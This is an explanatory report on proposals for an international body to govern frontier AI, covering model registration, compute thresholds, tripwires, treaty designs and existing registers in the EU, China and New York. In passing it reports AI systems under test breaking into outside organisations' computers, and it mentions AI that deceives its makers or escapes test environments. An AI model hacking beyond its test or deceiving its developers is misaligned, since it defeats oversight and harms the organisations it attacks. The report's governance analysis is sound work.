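# An international body for frontier AI: registering models, disclosing information and setting tripwires

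## The proposal and the terms it uses

In September 2024 scientists from China and the West met in Venice and called for an international body to deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It would bring together the government offices that oversee AI in each country and make sure states adopt at least three measures: registering the most capable AI models, disclosing information about them, and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that oblige someone to act. The idea became urgent in 2026, after AI systems under test broke into the computers of outside organisations and the leaders of twenty states and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution with similar tasks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). No such body exists, and around 400 scientists were still calling for one on 13 October 2026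 (bdnews24, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026).

### Models, compute, tests and institutes

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. The developer uses an automatic procedure that adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the model predicts its training material well. The developer then trains the model further to answer questions or to work as an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. Frontier models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. This threshold rises as the field advances, so a frontier model of 2024 is no longer one. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets anyone run or alter the models. These are called open-weight models, and nobody can recall them after publication.

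A legal rule needs a fixed line, and lawmakers have mostly drawn it in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that go into training a model. For the usual type of language model a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

A program splits the training text into fragments of words called tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations. The developer can calculate this figure before training starts, which is much of the reason the measure appeals to regulators.

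Compute measures only the effort that went into a model. Finding out what the model can do requires evaluations, which are structured tests of its abilities or tendencies. For instance, an evaluator might give a model access to a closed network of deliberately vulnerable computers and count how many it breaks into. Failure in such a test is weaker evidence than success, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools.

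Governments began to build offices for this work in November 2023, when Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia followed. Britain renamed its office the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in October 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. China's counterpart, CnAISDA, is a network of existing laboratories and research institutes that also handles dialogue with safety institutes abroad, as Zhao described it for Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance.

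Most of these offices run tests, do research and help to write standards, but cannot compel anybody. They can see a new model before its release only if the developer agrees, and sometimes the developer's government must agree too. Until 11 October 2026, for example, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving the British institute early access. The European Union's AI Office has far more power. It can demand documents from developers that sell in the EU, run its own evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. A register of models needs an office that can require developers to register, and few countries have one.

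### Five meetings of scientists

The Venice proposal came out of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that four computer scientists started in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. A small organisation, the Safe AI Forum, supports the meetings. It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, according to the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

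Each meeting has produced a joint statement, and the statements differ considerably in how much international organization they call for. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, dates the first meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, to 18–20 October 2023. The scientists there called for an international "coordination process" and left binding duties to domestic law. In Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on red lines, things that AI must never do. They first proposed an international body in Venice that September. The Shanghai statement of July 2025, which concerned AI systems that deceive their makers, proposed one again, to coordinate standards and verification for global red lines.

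A fifth meeting, on cyberattacks and biological misuse, took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The English text, printed at the end of Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), proposes no new institution. The signatories asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity for evaluation and to share information about threats. London was still the latest meeting when Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) appeared in June. The Venice meeting still provides the series' fullest outline of an international body, though the scientists have not called for one at every meeting.

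More than thirty people signed in Venice. Besides the four conveners, they included Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing laureate; Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland; the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying; Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's AI safety institute; and researchers at two developers, Anthropic in the United States and Zhipu AI in China. Their signatures don't commit any government, but they carry some weight in Beijing because three of the signatories, Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, are among the leaders of CnAISDA, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the conveners, said in the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the IDAIS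 statements in making policy, but he didn't name a specific policy.

### What the Venice statement proposes

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns that loss of human control over AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for everyone, and that the science to prevent this does not yet exist. It calls safety a global public good, meaning that every country benefits from it no matter who pays, and urges states to treat it as an area of cooperation separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities.

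The signatories propose that each state first build an authority that can detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. Together, these authorities would draw up a global contingency plan for severe incidents. In the longer term, states would create an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe. The proposed body comes early in this sequence. The signatories present it as a first means of coordination and expect states to go further later.

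The body's basic job would be to bring national authorities together to develop and audit AI safety regulations across jurisdictions. Two published versions of the proposal differ on how soon the auditing would start. The IDAIS statement has "auditing", while the version in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, by Gardels, has "eventual auditing" (he co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting). A body that audits its members from the start would be much more ambitious than one that might do so later.

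The body would also "ensure" that states adopt and implement a minimal set of measures, including registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories don't define these three terms. Registration usually means entering a model, its developer and basic facts about it in an official record. Disclosure usually means giving more information, such as test results and a description of safeguards, to a national authority, the international body or the public. A tripwire is usually a measured capability or an event, chosen in advance, that requires someone to respond in a specified way. For example, a developer might have to halt training once a model passes a given test of its ability to copy itself to other machines.

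The statement is less clear about whether states must require incident reporting and contingency plans. In the summary near the top, national authorities commit to both alongside the three measures. The detailed passage omits them from the minimal set, and the signatories leave it to "experts and safety authorities" to establish them. If the detailed passage governs, a state could meet the body's requirements without obliging any developer to report that a system had escaped its test environment.

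Over time the body could also set standards for the checks that states impose on developers, and enforce them with verification methods, which are independent ways of finding out whether a claim is true. The signatories' one example of a penalty is that states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance with global standards. A developer from a country that ignored the standards would then lose customers abroad. The signatories describe this enforcement as mutual, meaning that states would apply the penalty to one another. They propose it for these later standards and name no penalty for a state that keeps no register.

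The checks on developers form what the signatories call a Safety Assurance Framework. It works in steps:

1. Scientists and governments agree on red lines and, some way below them, on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be coming close to a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer submits a safety case to its national authority before deployment. This is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe.
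4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.
5. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone runs it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The standard of proof in step 3 varies between the versions. The IDAIS text requires a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Gardels's version requires a transparent and explainable demonstration that the probability of harm is low. Either standard would be hard to meet, given the signatories' view that testing yields only a coarse understanding of a model. What counts as deployment is also unclear. The signatories want developers to show that the systems they "develop or deploy" will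 not cross red lines, yet the safety case is due before deployment, and a company can run a powerful model internally for months before it releases anything.

The last part of the proposal is research funding. States, philanthropists, companies and experts would set up Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would grow to a "significant fraction" of world spending on AI research and development, or to a third of it in Gardels's version. Much of the research would develop verification methods that protect commercial and state secrets. At first these would let a state check a developer's test results and confirm that the promised safeguards are in place. Later they might let states check one another, including their declarations of large training runs. The signatories list independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. The need for this research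 implies that in 2024 nobody could do these checks to a standard that rival states would trust.

### What the signatories left open

Al-Sibai notes in *Leading AI Scientists Warn AI Could Escape Control at Any Moment* that the signatories had not decided whether the body would belong to the United Nations. The UN has since set up two AI forums, but neither does the work proposed for this body. The International Scientific Panel on AI advances scientific understanding and informs UN deliberations, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for discussion, where all UN members met to discuss AI for the first time in July 2026, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Outside the UN, the most similar body is the network of national institutes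 that ten countries and the EU agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024. Its members run joint testing exercises, but they have no authority over one another, and China was not among the founders.

The Venice text also doesn't specify who would keep the register. In one passage national authorities "commit to implement" registration, and in another the body ensures that states adopt it, which together suggest national registers under international supervision. The earlier Oxford statement, IDAIS (2023), also suggests national registers, because it placed mandatory registration under domestic regulation and said its purpose was to let governments see emerging risks. But the Venice text doesn't rule out a central register. With national registers, the body would know only what each state passes on, and two states might register quite different things. With a central register, developers or governments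 would have to give sensitive facts to an organisation in which their rivals also sit. The scientists' letter of October 2026 gives an international body a registry of security incidents to keep, but not one of models.

The signatories also did not settle who sets the tripwires. They wrote that "we should set early-warning thresholds", but "we" could mean scientists, national authorities or the body. They did not explain how these thresholds relate to tripwires, or what should happen when a tripwire is crossed. In London in 2026, the group addressed one field, cyber capability. It said governments and developers should jointly set the capability levels that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay, and should write those levels into a legal compact. This would give developers, who know the models best but also lose most from a low threshold, a say in the limits on their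 own products.

The proposal does not mention military models. The signatories refer to "frontier AI developers" and "models" without making exceptions, so a literal reading would include an army's systems. But states commonly exempt their armed forces from civilian safety rules, and a government could fairly claim that the omission leaves its defence ministry exempt. Either reading causes problems because the models are general-purpose. If military models are exempt, a state can avoid registering a model by moving its training run into a defence programme. If they are covered, the state must tell its rivals something about systems that it may want to use against them.

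The rest of the proposal depends on what "ensure" means when a state refuses to adopt the measures. It could mean that the body checks which states have adopted them and publishes the result or, more strongly, that it penalises those that have not, although a treaty binds only the states that join it. The United States opposed a global regulatory body at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, urged governments to build their own institutions and cooperate by sharing best practices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are all American companies, so without US consent other states could regulate their models only through the markets where those companies sell.

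## Choosing the body's powers

A designer has to settle early what the body may do about a state or a company that refuses the measures, because its powers determine how much it must find out and which governments would accept it. From weakest to strongest, the main options are:

- a forum, where national authorities exchange test results and warnings
- a standard-setter, which writes common rules that states may adopt
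- an auditor of national authorities, which checks whether each state has adopted the rules and applies them
- an inspectorate, whose own staff examine companies and data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where developers train and run models
- an authority that can order a developer to pause training or withdraw a model
- a body that enforces a ban on some kinds of AI altogether

States can decide how much power the body has separately from how strict the rules are. They could create an inspectorate to enforce very lax rules, or sign a total ban without creating any body to enforce it.

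### What the powers are for

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that international institutions might do. Four concern science and access: supporting safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing frontier AI, and distributing it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and data.

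Which of these jobs a body needs to do depends on the problem. If the only problem is that companies face conflicting national regulations, common standards and some help applying them are enough. In Ho and colleagues' scheme, monitoring and control of inputs become necessary when states compete so hard that each is tempted to loosen its own safety rules. Standards are therefore enough for a designer who thinks governments mostly lack expertise, but a designer who expects governments to cheat needs a body that can detect it.

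Ho and colleagues sketch four possible institutions, and the Venice body most resembles their Advanced AI Governance Organization. To monitor its members, that organisation could rely on states' own reports, as the Paris Agreement on climate change does. It could also review national regulators, as the international aviation body does, or even find and inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues don't choose between these options, but they warn that states are harder to bring to agreement when monitoring is more intrusive.

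The Venice body would audit national authorities, or serve only as a forum if its members postponed the auditing. It would not judge any model, and any power to block one would belong to the state.

### An inspectorate and a conditional pause

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) goes further and proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance, and promote research and access to AI. This "dual mandate" gives countries that will never train a frontier model a reason to join. It also means the agency would exist to help AI development go ahead safely and would have no mandate to prevent it. An earlier proposal by Trager and others would have an international organisation certify whole countries, whereas Belfield's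 agency would monitor individual companies and facilities.

Belfield expects the agency to grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test a new generation of models, which he expected to happen in 2025.
2. The institutes set up secure ways to share data and test models together.
3. Governments turn the shared practice into agreed safeguards at the AI summits, a series of intergovernmental meetings that Britain began in 2023.
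4. Monitoring begins, at first simply by checking that companies have published the safety policies they promised and comparing these with national law and with what independent testers found. Engineers also try out ways to monitor compliance remotely.
5. Auditors enter data centres on a trial basis, to make sure that nobody has tampered with monitoring features on the chips.

Under this scheme, national regulators keep the power to stop a model. Belfield thinks they may start to approve large training runs in advance and later authorise releases too. The agency would check that the regulators all work to the same standard.

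*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would itself require a developer to pause work on a model if AI safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The institutes would set a compute threshold, and they or other public bodies would test models above it at intervals during development, with access to the models' inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit developers' security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten think it would work only if both the United States and China joined.

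The paper's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but in the detailed provisions the institutes only judge the risk, and the states must carry out the pause. A government that disliked the verdict could fail to act, and the other members would then have to treat this as a breach of the treaty. The provisions also have no rule for resolving disagreements between institutes. This matters because, as Scholefield and colleagues report from other research, an institute may be able to run the deepest tests only on models from its own jurisdiction. The American and Chinese institutes would then each be the main judge of their own country's models, and each side would have to trust the other's results.

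### Compute caps, a joint laboratory and a ban

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed in 2023 that governments stop private companies from advancing the frontier at all. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a later version of their plan, has two compute thresholds. Only a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) could train models above the upper threshold, 10^24 operations. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. MAGIC would be a single closed laboratory with an isolated network and staff from all the member countries. Between the thresholds, a company could train a model if it convinced a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk was acceptably low. Training below the lower threshold would be unregulated.

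MAGIC would also maintain an emergency system for halting a training run or withdrawing a released model. Regulators would rehearse its use, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The proposal's weak point is the licensing between the thresholds. Miotti puts the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear regulators do, but concedes that experts do not yet know how to show that a powerful model is safe. A strict regulator might therefore license almost nothing.

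The treaty drafted to go with this plan sets a very strict rule but creates hardly any institution. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states ban civilian and military models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and regulate those above 10^21. States promise only to negotiate in good faith about an agency. In the meantime, each state would enforce the ban at home, declare its own large concentrations of chips and report suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto action. The ban covers possession and use, and the article that imposes it makes no exception for existing models. It would therefore have made it illegal to run GPT-4, which by Belfield's figure took 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

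*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. States would leave existing models in use but ban new training above 10^24 operations, and would approve and monitor training between 10^22 and that cap. The cap is low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two open-weight models from 2025, took roughly four and five times as many operations.

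Better algorithms could keep improving models that stay under a compute cap, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, with states checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The coalition would pressure outsiders through export controls and sanctions and, "if needed", disrupt their work on superintelligence.

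In June 2026 Miotti argued in Persuasion, an online magazine, for an international ban on superintelligence, this time without a joint laboratory or a numerical threshold. Each country would enforce the ban at home, and members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. He argued that tests before release fall far short because developers do not understand how their models work and nobody knows how to control one that is much more capable than people. In September his *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* added that merely slowing development would leave the danger in place, and that countries should start with bilateral agreements. Without a threshold, somebody has to decide when a model in training is too close to superintelligence, and the June essay contains no procedure for that.

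| Design | What it asks of states | What someone must be able to check | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venice body (forum, then auditor) | Adopt registration, disclosure and tripwires; accept audits of their regulations | Whether each state applies the measures | The state |
| Ho and colleagues' governance organisation (standard-setter, perhaps auditor or inspectorate) | Adopt common standards; perhaps accept monitoring | Anything from states' own reports to the use of large data centres | Left open |
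| Belfield's agency (inspectorate) | Align national rules; eventually admit auditors to data centres | Companies' tests and security; large training runs | The national regulator |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty (conditional pause) | Have models above a threshold audited; pause those that the institutes reject | Models' dangerous abilities during development; chip sales and cloud use | Institutes decide, states carry it out |
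| Miotti's cap and joint laboratory (ban with one exception) | Ban training above 10^24 operations outside MAGIC | Compute used in training; developers' evidence of safety | MAGIC and the regulators it certifies |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement (enforced ban) | Ban training above 10^24 operations; restrict research; put chips under monitoring | Where AI chips are and what they are doing; secret research | The coalition, led by the United States and China |
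| Miotti's 2026 case in Persuasion (ban without a central body) | Ban superintelligence at home; act against outsiders | Chip supply and data centres, partly by satellite | Each state at home; members together abroad |

### Secrets, industry and concentrated power

Ho and colleagues observe that states may refuse a strong agreement because they fear that rivals will cheat in secret and that inspectors will pass state secrets to those rivals. Closer inspection eases the first fear but worsens the second, because inspectors learn more. Scher and colleagues accept leaks of sensitive information as a risk of their design. The usual proposed solution is automated monitoring, which could show what a chip is being used for without revealing the work itself. Belfield favours this but says it still needs a good deal of research and pilot projects.

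A joint laboratory would also be a target for theft, since it would hold all the world's most dangerous models in one place. RAND, an American research institute, grades AI developers' security on a five-level scale. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company had reached the third level, at which defences would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. MAGIC would have to keep out state intelligence services, which is much harder.

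The designers say less about capture by industry, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, but the conditions for it exist. Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies, and these companies know their own models better than any outsider. If the body had the power to stop models, the companies would have a strong motive to influence its thresholds and appointments. Scholefield and colleagues deal with part of the problem by reserving the most sensitive tests for public bodies. Weak bodies are vulnerable too, because an institute that sees new models only with the developer's consent has reason not to offend the developer. A body of any strength would therefore need its own experts and a legal right of access.

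The number of companies a body would regulate depends on whether its compute threshold rises or falls. Belfield expects governments to raise it as the frontier advances, so that it catches only the largest developers. Miotti's draft treaty would lower it, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 operations in 2023 would have to fall to 10^22 by 2027 to hold capability steady, and it would then cover far smaller developers.

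Concentration of power is the most serious objection to the joint laboratory. MAGIC would be the only AGI project in the world, and whoever controlled it would control whatever it built. Miotti answers that a few private companies already hold this power without democratic oversight. Scholefield and colleagues avoid the problem by giving no exemption to an international laboratory. Scher and colleagues, whose council would start with two members, admit that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse but think the present race carries more of that risk.

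The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China has about 15%, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). Most other countries can't train a frontier model, so they depend on open-weight models or foreign cloud companies. Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering an alternative would deepen this dependence and push users towards unmonitored channels. He still favours an international institution with functions like the IAEA's, so his objection applies mainly to bodies that restrict access and offer nothing in return.

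### Starting weak or starting strong

One argument for starting with weak powers is speed, since national institutes can exchange test results without a new treaty and need to share few secrets. Belfield also expects each step to create pressure for the next, because companies would rather submit one set of documents than a dozen and governments want to know that others are not undercutting them. Testing would also produce evidence about the scale of the risks, on which he sees no scientific consensus yet. He points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

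Those who want a strong body from the start reply that a weak one could make matters worse. Miotti developed this argument against companies' voluntary safety policies, which let development continue until tests show that a model is dangerous. By then the model already exists, and the company decides what to do about it. An international forum that endorsed such policies would lend them the authority of governments, and politicians could cite it as a reason to do nothing more. Scher and colleagues doubt that a standard-setter could help at all, since nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, adds that companies won't stop by themselves. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries did the same.

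The best argument for giving the body strong powers from the start is that time may be short. In Persuasion, Miotti warned that within a few years superintelligence might take so little hardware that monitoring becomes impossible. If so, a body that grows slowly might get its inspectors too late for them to be useful. Belfield's agency has the same weakness, because it relies on frontier training staying expensive and concentrated. He accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

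The strong proposals have made little headway. Under Miotti's timetable, most of the major AI powers would have signed a treaty within twelve months of the British summit of November 2023, but none has signed one. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's essay, dismisses solutions of this kind as "both unrealistic and ineffectual". It favours testing and approval under government standards, and argues that a ban could deprive the world of useful tools, such as AI that designs vaccines against engineered viruses. But gradual growth has a mixed record. The institutes that Belfield counted on do test models, yet Washington was able to cut off the British institute's early access to American ones.

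In practice both camps propose stages. Scher and colleagues have a staged plan, and Miotti's begins with a cap in a single country. They differ from Belfield on whether states should agree on the end point before they begin. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. They advise listing the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them, and specifying the means of verification in the first text. The Venice body could begin as a forum and auditor, with dates already fixed for talks on inspections and on a power to pause. But a deadline for talks does not oblige states to agree, so a state that wanted the body to stay weak could still keep it weak.

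## Registering frontier models

Registration requires less of developers than disclosure or tripwires do, and even a body that was only a forum could agree on a common form for it. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), published by the research organisation Convergence Analysis, contains the most detailed plan for a register. Under this plan, each national government would keep a central database of frontier models, and developers would enter a model before the public could use it.

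The case for registration rests on what governments already require in other industries. A company that registers must name someone to accept legal papers for it, so that others can sue it. Food plants and drug factories register with the US Food and Drug Administration, and chemical suppliers register any substance they make in or import into the EU above one tonne a year. Governments mostly know what developers choose to tell them about frontier models. With a register, officials could see which models exist, find the company responsible when one does harm, and write later rules for a defined group of models. They could also quickly tell each other which model was involved in an emergency that crossed borders.

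The register would be minimal. Developers would report facts they already have, and registering a model would not mean that anyone had approved it. McKernon and colleagues leave out licences and compulsory standards because safety tests are too immature to enforce with confidence, and because a light scheme will meet less resistance from industry. Without them, a government could learn about a dangerous model and have no power to stop it. McKernon and colleagues insist that the register is no "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but they list licensing, audits and compulsory off switches among the things it could later support, so a wary developer has some reason to doubt this.

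### Which models to cover

Most registration rules for general-purpose models start from training compute. The rule of thumb given earlier multiplies parameters by tokens by six. The six comes from the arithmetic of training: for each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Two models from 2024 show how it works. They are well behind the frontier now, but their developers published the figures:

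- Llama 3.1 405B (Meta): 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations
- DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek): 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Llama's training compute is above the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in the EU's law but below the 10^26 in New York's. DeepSeek-V3 is below both.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called the active parameters, for each token. The rest do no arithmetic for that token, so the active number is the right one to use when estimating training compute. Using the total instead would give 6 × 10^25 operations and wrongly put the model above the EU's threshold. A register therefore has to specify how developers should calculate training compute.

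The formula covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever led to success. In the earlier example, pretraining a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the model then generates another 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions and the developer trains it on all of them. Generating takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes about six, so this stage adds 8 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold, although pretraining alone was below it.

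Lawmakers have recognized this problem. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower material), reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU's legislators also counted the computation used to produce artificial training data.

Distillation is harder to deal with, because the operations used to train a large model don't appear in the total for a small model trained on its answers. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended text has no such clause.

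Training compute also excludes the compute used to run the model after training. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together. The system could therefore become much more capable while its entry in the register remained accurate.

Any fixed compute threshold becomes outdated as training gets more efficient. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls about tenfold every two years. DeepSeek reported that V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks it tried, with less than a tenth of the compute. Developers also keep spending more on training, so more models cross the threshold each year. Without revision, a threshold will eventually cover many ordinary models and miss small ones that can do what only the largest could do before. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lets the European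 Commission change the threshold for this reason.

McKernon and colleagues would use several measures at once. In their example, a developer registers a model that meets any of these conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data
- at least 10^12 active parameters
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk area or has been shown to make dangerous work there easier

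The high-risk areas are nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of a model to copy or improve itself. The limit for these areas is low because even a small specialised model can be dangerous. McKernon and colleagues chose the other limits to exclude every model released before January 2024, which spared developers from registering older models but has nothing to do with how risky a model is.

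A threshold based on capability would be closer to what governments worry about. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it belongs in the register, and that will usually be the developer, who may prefer a low result.

Experts disagree about how far to rely on compute. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in late 2024 to rate 98 statements, and 166 took part. Some liked compute thresholds because outsiders can check them, while others thought that developers could game them or that the thresholds would soon stop working. Most agreed that compute alone should never decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable. This matters less for a register, which only has to pick out the models that officials should know about. The survey is weaker evidence on whether to have thresholds, because Schuett and colleagues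 didn't ask that directly and acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

New York adds a revenue test. A developer has to register only if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that California uses the same compute and revenue figures. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and the test exempts small firms. But a laboratory with billions from investors and no revenue would not have to register, however capable its model, and neither would a state laboratory.

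A sensible rule for an international register would set a threshold for total training compute, with a lower threshold for specialised models, and let an authority add any model that tests show to be dangerous. The European Commission has a similar power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. A developer's other obligations could depend on its revenue, but low revenue is a poor reason to leave a model out of the register.

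### When the duty begins

A developer could register a model when it plans the training run, when training ends, when its own staff start to use the model, or when it releases the model. McKernon and colleagues choose registration at release. By then the facts are reliable, whereas before training a developer can't know what the model will be able to do or how much compute the later stages will take. Registering at release also leaves out the many versions that nobody outside the developer ever uses. Release exposes a model to many people, who may find uses for it, or ways to attack it, that the developer didn't foresee.

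They concede that a model could do harm before release, if someone steals it or it escapes control in testing, and they think governments should eventually follow development from the inside. US rules already take this approach in other industries. Manufacturers must register pesticides before making them, and regulators review nuclear plants from the design stage. The case for starting early has grown stronger since 2024. The AI systems that broke into outside organisations in 2026 were being tested at the time, so a duty to register that begins at release can come too late.

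EU law requires notice closer to the training run. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. The legislators reasoned that developers reserve their computers well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold.

Developers could register a model in stages. They would first file a short entry before training, with the developer's name, the location and the planned compute, then the actual figures before anyone uses the model for work inside the company, and finally the terms of release. The early entry would reveal what a company intends to build next, and some planned runs will fail or never start, so officials could keep that entry confidential and let developers mark a run as abandoned. A developer might plan for 9 × 10^25 operations, see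 good results and continue past the 10^26 threshold, so the duty to register should also apply as soon as the total crosses it.

### The registers that exist

Governments have set up several registers for different purposes. Since a mayoral order in 2019, New York City has listed the algorithms its agencies use. The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, which the Act defines by their use in areas such as education and policing. The database works mainly as a directory of contacts. The table covers the four schemes that come closest to a register of frontier models.

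| Scheme | Who must report | What they report | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 52 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations | That the model meets the threshold, with supporting information | The Commission; the public sees a list of models |
| China's filing rules | Providers of services that generate content or could sway public opinion | Provider's name, field of use, self-assessment | The internet regulator; the public sees lists of filings |
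| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Owners, addresses and contacts | A state office; the public sees a list of companies |
| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded in January 2025) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Training plans, security of the model, test results | The federal government |

The EU's scheme is the closest to what the Venice signatories seem to have had in mind, because it identifies individual models. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and if the Commission agrees, the model stays off the public list. The list need not include a model's size, compute or training data, and the Act protects trade secrets.

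China's rules have a different aim, which McKernon and colleagues describe as mainly to manage the effect of AI on public opinion. The government started the algorithm registry in 2021 and extended it over the next two years to services that generate text, images and other content. Providers file within ten days of publication. There is no compute threshold, so a small chatbot may need a filing while a very large model that a company uses only for its own research needs none.

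New York's register is the newest. A portal opened on 10 November 2026, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires a company to list its names, addresses, main owners and three contacts, but not its models. A company must renew its statement when ownership of a model is transferred, even though the statement need not say which models it has. DIGIT, the state office that runs the scheme, can ask for more information, so companies could later have to list their models. DIGIT must also publish a list of registered companies, but that duty starts only on 1 January, and no list seems to have appeared before then.

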